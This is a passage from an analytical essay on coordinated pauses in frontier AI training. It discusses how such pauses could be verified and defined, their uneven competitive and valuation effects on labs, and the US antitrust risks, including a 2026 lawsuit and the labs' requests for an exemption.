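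Large training runs are the easiest activity to check. They need many chips in a few data centers, so auditors could compare a lab's records of computing use with its cloud bills and electricity consumption. Evaluators inside the labs could check what the chips were doing, which is harder to judge from outside because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Small experiments are harder still to check because researchers can spread them across ordinary computing work.

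Irving's two versions of a pause differ on this point. In one, a lab stops only its frontier training runs, which outsiders can check more easily, but it keeps finding better methods and can recover much of the lost time later. In the other, the lab also stops small-scale research on capabilities, which slows progress more but is much harder to verify.

Labs would also need a shared definition of a pause. OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's six-week delay, announced at the end of November, covered pretraining. Labs that chose their own definitions would be tempted to stop whatever they needed least. If several labs announced pauses of the same length, investors might not notice that one had given up far more than another.

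In Irving's plan, letting a lab define its own pause makes the pause easier to start, but competitors who want to match it have to work out what would count as a match. A common definition could fix this by listing the activities that must stop, setting a limit on computing for each, and explaining how to treat a partly trained model.

### Labs at different stages

The same rule can affect two labs differently. Suppose every lab stops pretraining on the same day for six months. One lab has just finished pretraining its next model and can still refine and sell it. Another was about to start pretraining its own. For most of the pause, customers will be comparing the first lab's new model with the second lab's old one, so the second lab could lose market share.

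Losing two points would cost it about 38 in the pricing example, on top of the 21 that a joint pause costs. The lab with the finished model would gain most of those two points and might even be better off than if nobody had paused.

Starting each lab's pause after its next release would protect the lab that was about to train, but it would give every lab a reason to rush out a release. A common monthly limit on the computing used for training would be simpler to describe, but a limit high enough for the leaders to accept might not affect a smaller lab at all, and one low enough to slow the smaller lab would force the leaders to cut far more. Labs could also agree to release nothing new until the pause ended, although that would hurt customers and make the antitrust problem worse.

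Any of these rules would favor some labs, which will presumably support it. An investor should therefore check where each lab is in its training schedule before assuming that a joint pause has left that lab's position unchanged.

Treating all labs equally would not protect them if the whole industry lost its funding. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would probably break that momentum and lead to an "AI winter". The main evidence is the market's reaction to the turmoil at Nvidia in November, which was unrelated to a pause.

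A joint pause could still lower a lab's value by reducing profits across the industry, even if the lab kept its position relative to rivals. If investors concluded that the pause would permanently reduce future profits by a tenth, beyond the effect of the delay, the lab in the example would lose another 66 and be worth 813, less than if it had paused alone. The broad market's quick recovery in September is some evidence against such a loss, but the labs had not paused together.

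### Why an agreement could break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. They condemn some agreements between competitors without making that comparison, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Anyone who proves that such an agreement harmed them can claim three times their losses.

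An agreement by leading labs not to train better models for six months looks a lot like a limit on output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. That was also an agreement to slow down a technology, though it made the public less safe.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to let it argue that competition itself was harmful. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision arguably prevents the authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

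There are also good arguments that labs can do a great deal legally:

- Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab that decides by itself to stop, as Irving proposes, has agreed to nothing, even if others later make the same decision.
- Labs can ask the government together for a law that slows them all. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even when the law would reduce competition.
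- A narrow agreement on testing or security restricts competition less than an agreement on the pace of research. Several of the Chamber's experts thought the existing rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation, and one suggested using a standard-setting organization.
- Labs can ask for guidance in advance. The Justice Department issues business review letters, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

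Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests, because existing law offers several routes with different degrees of protection.

Conditional promises are riskier than Irving's first step. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused the coupon publisher Valassis of inviting its main rival to collude, and Valassis settled. The company had told investors on a call that it would stop its price war but would resume it if the rival didn't do the same.

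A public promise to keep training stopped only if rivals stop too is similar in form to Valassis's statement, though a lab would have a much better reason for making it. The comparison is an inference, since no authority has applied that case to an AI pause. But it suggests that the clear, matched promise that works best in the payoff tables could also be the easiest to attack in court. A lab that paused without mentioning its rivals would be safer legally but would give them less reason to join.

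### The lawsuit and the requests for an exemption

The September endorsements quickly led to a lawsuit. AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They claim the coordination may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), which appeared on September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay.

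The plaintiffs will have to show there was an agreement. The executives' public statements seem like weak evidence of one, since none contained a specific promise to slow research. If labs actually jointly stopped training, plaintiffs would have a much stronger case and could point to customers who had to wait for a better product.

Before going further, the labs asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration meant that the leading labs were trying to keep competitors out.

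FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was skeptical too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits. Another senior American official was more open, and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

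Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill before the September debate. But in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing whether Congress should create one, and almost all opposed it. Many preferred guidance from the authorities, partly because it is easier to change than a law. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

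Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. They would rather structure safety talks without an exemption.

Guidance would leave investors with some risk, because a business review letter describes only what the Justice Department intends to do. Customers like the ones who sued in September could still go to court. An exemption passed by Congress could protect the labs from those suits too. A law requiring every lab to pause would also avoid the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government and wouldn't need to agree with each other. Amodei's proposed waiting period for every frontier lab would work this way, but a government would have to be willing to impose it.
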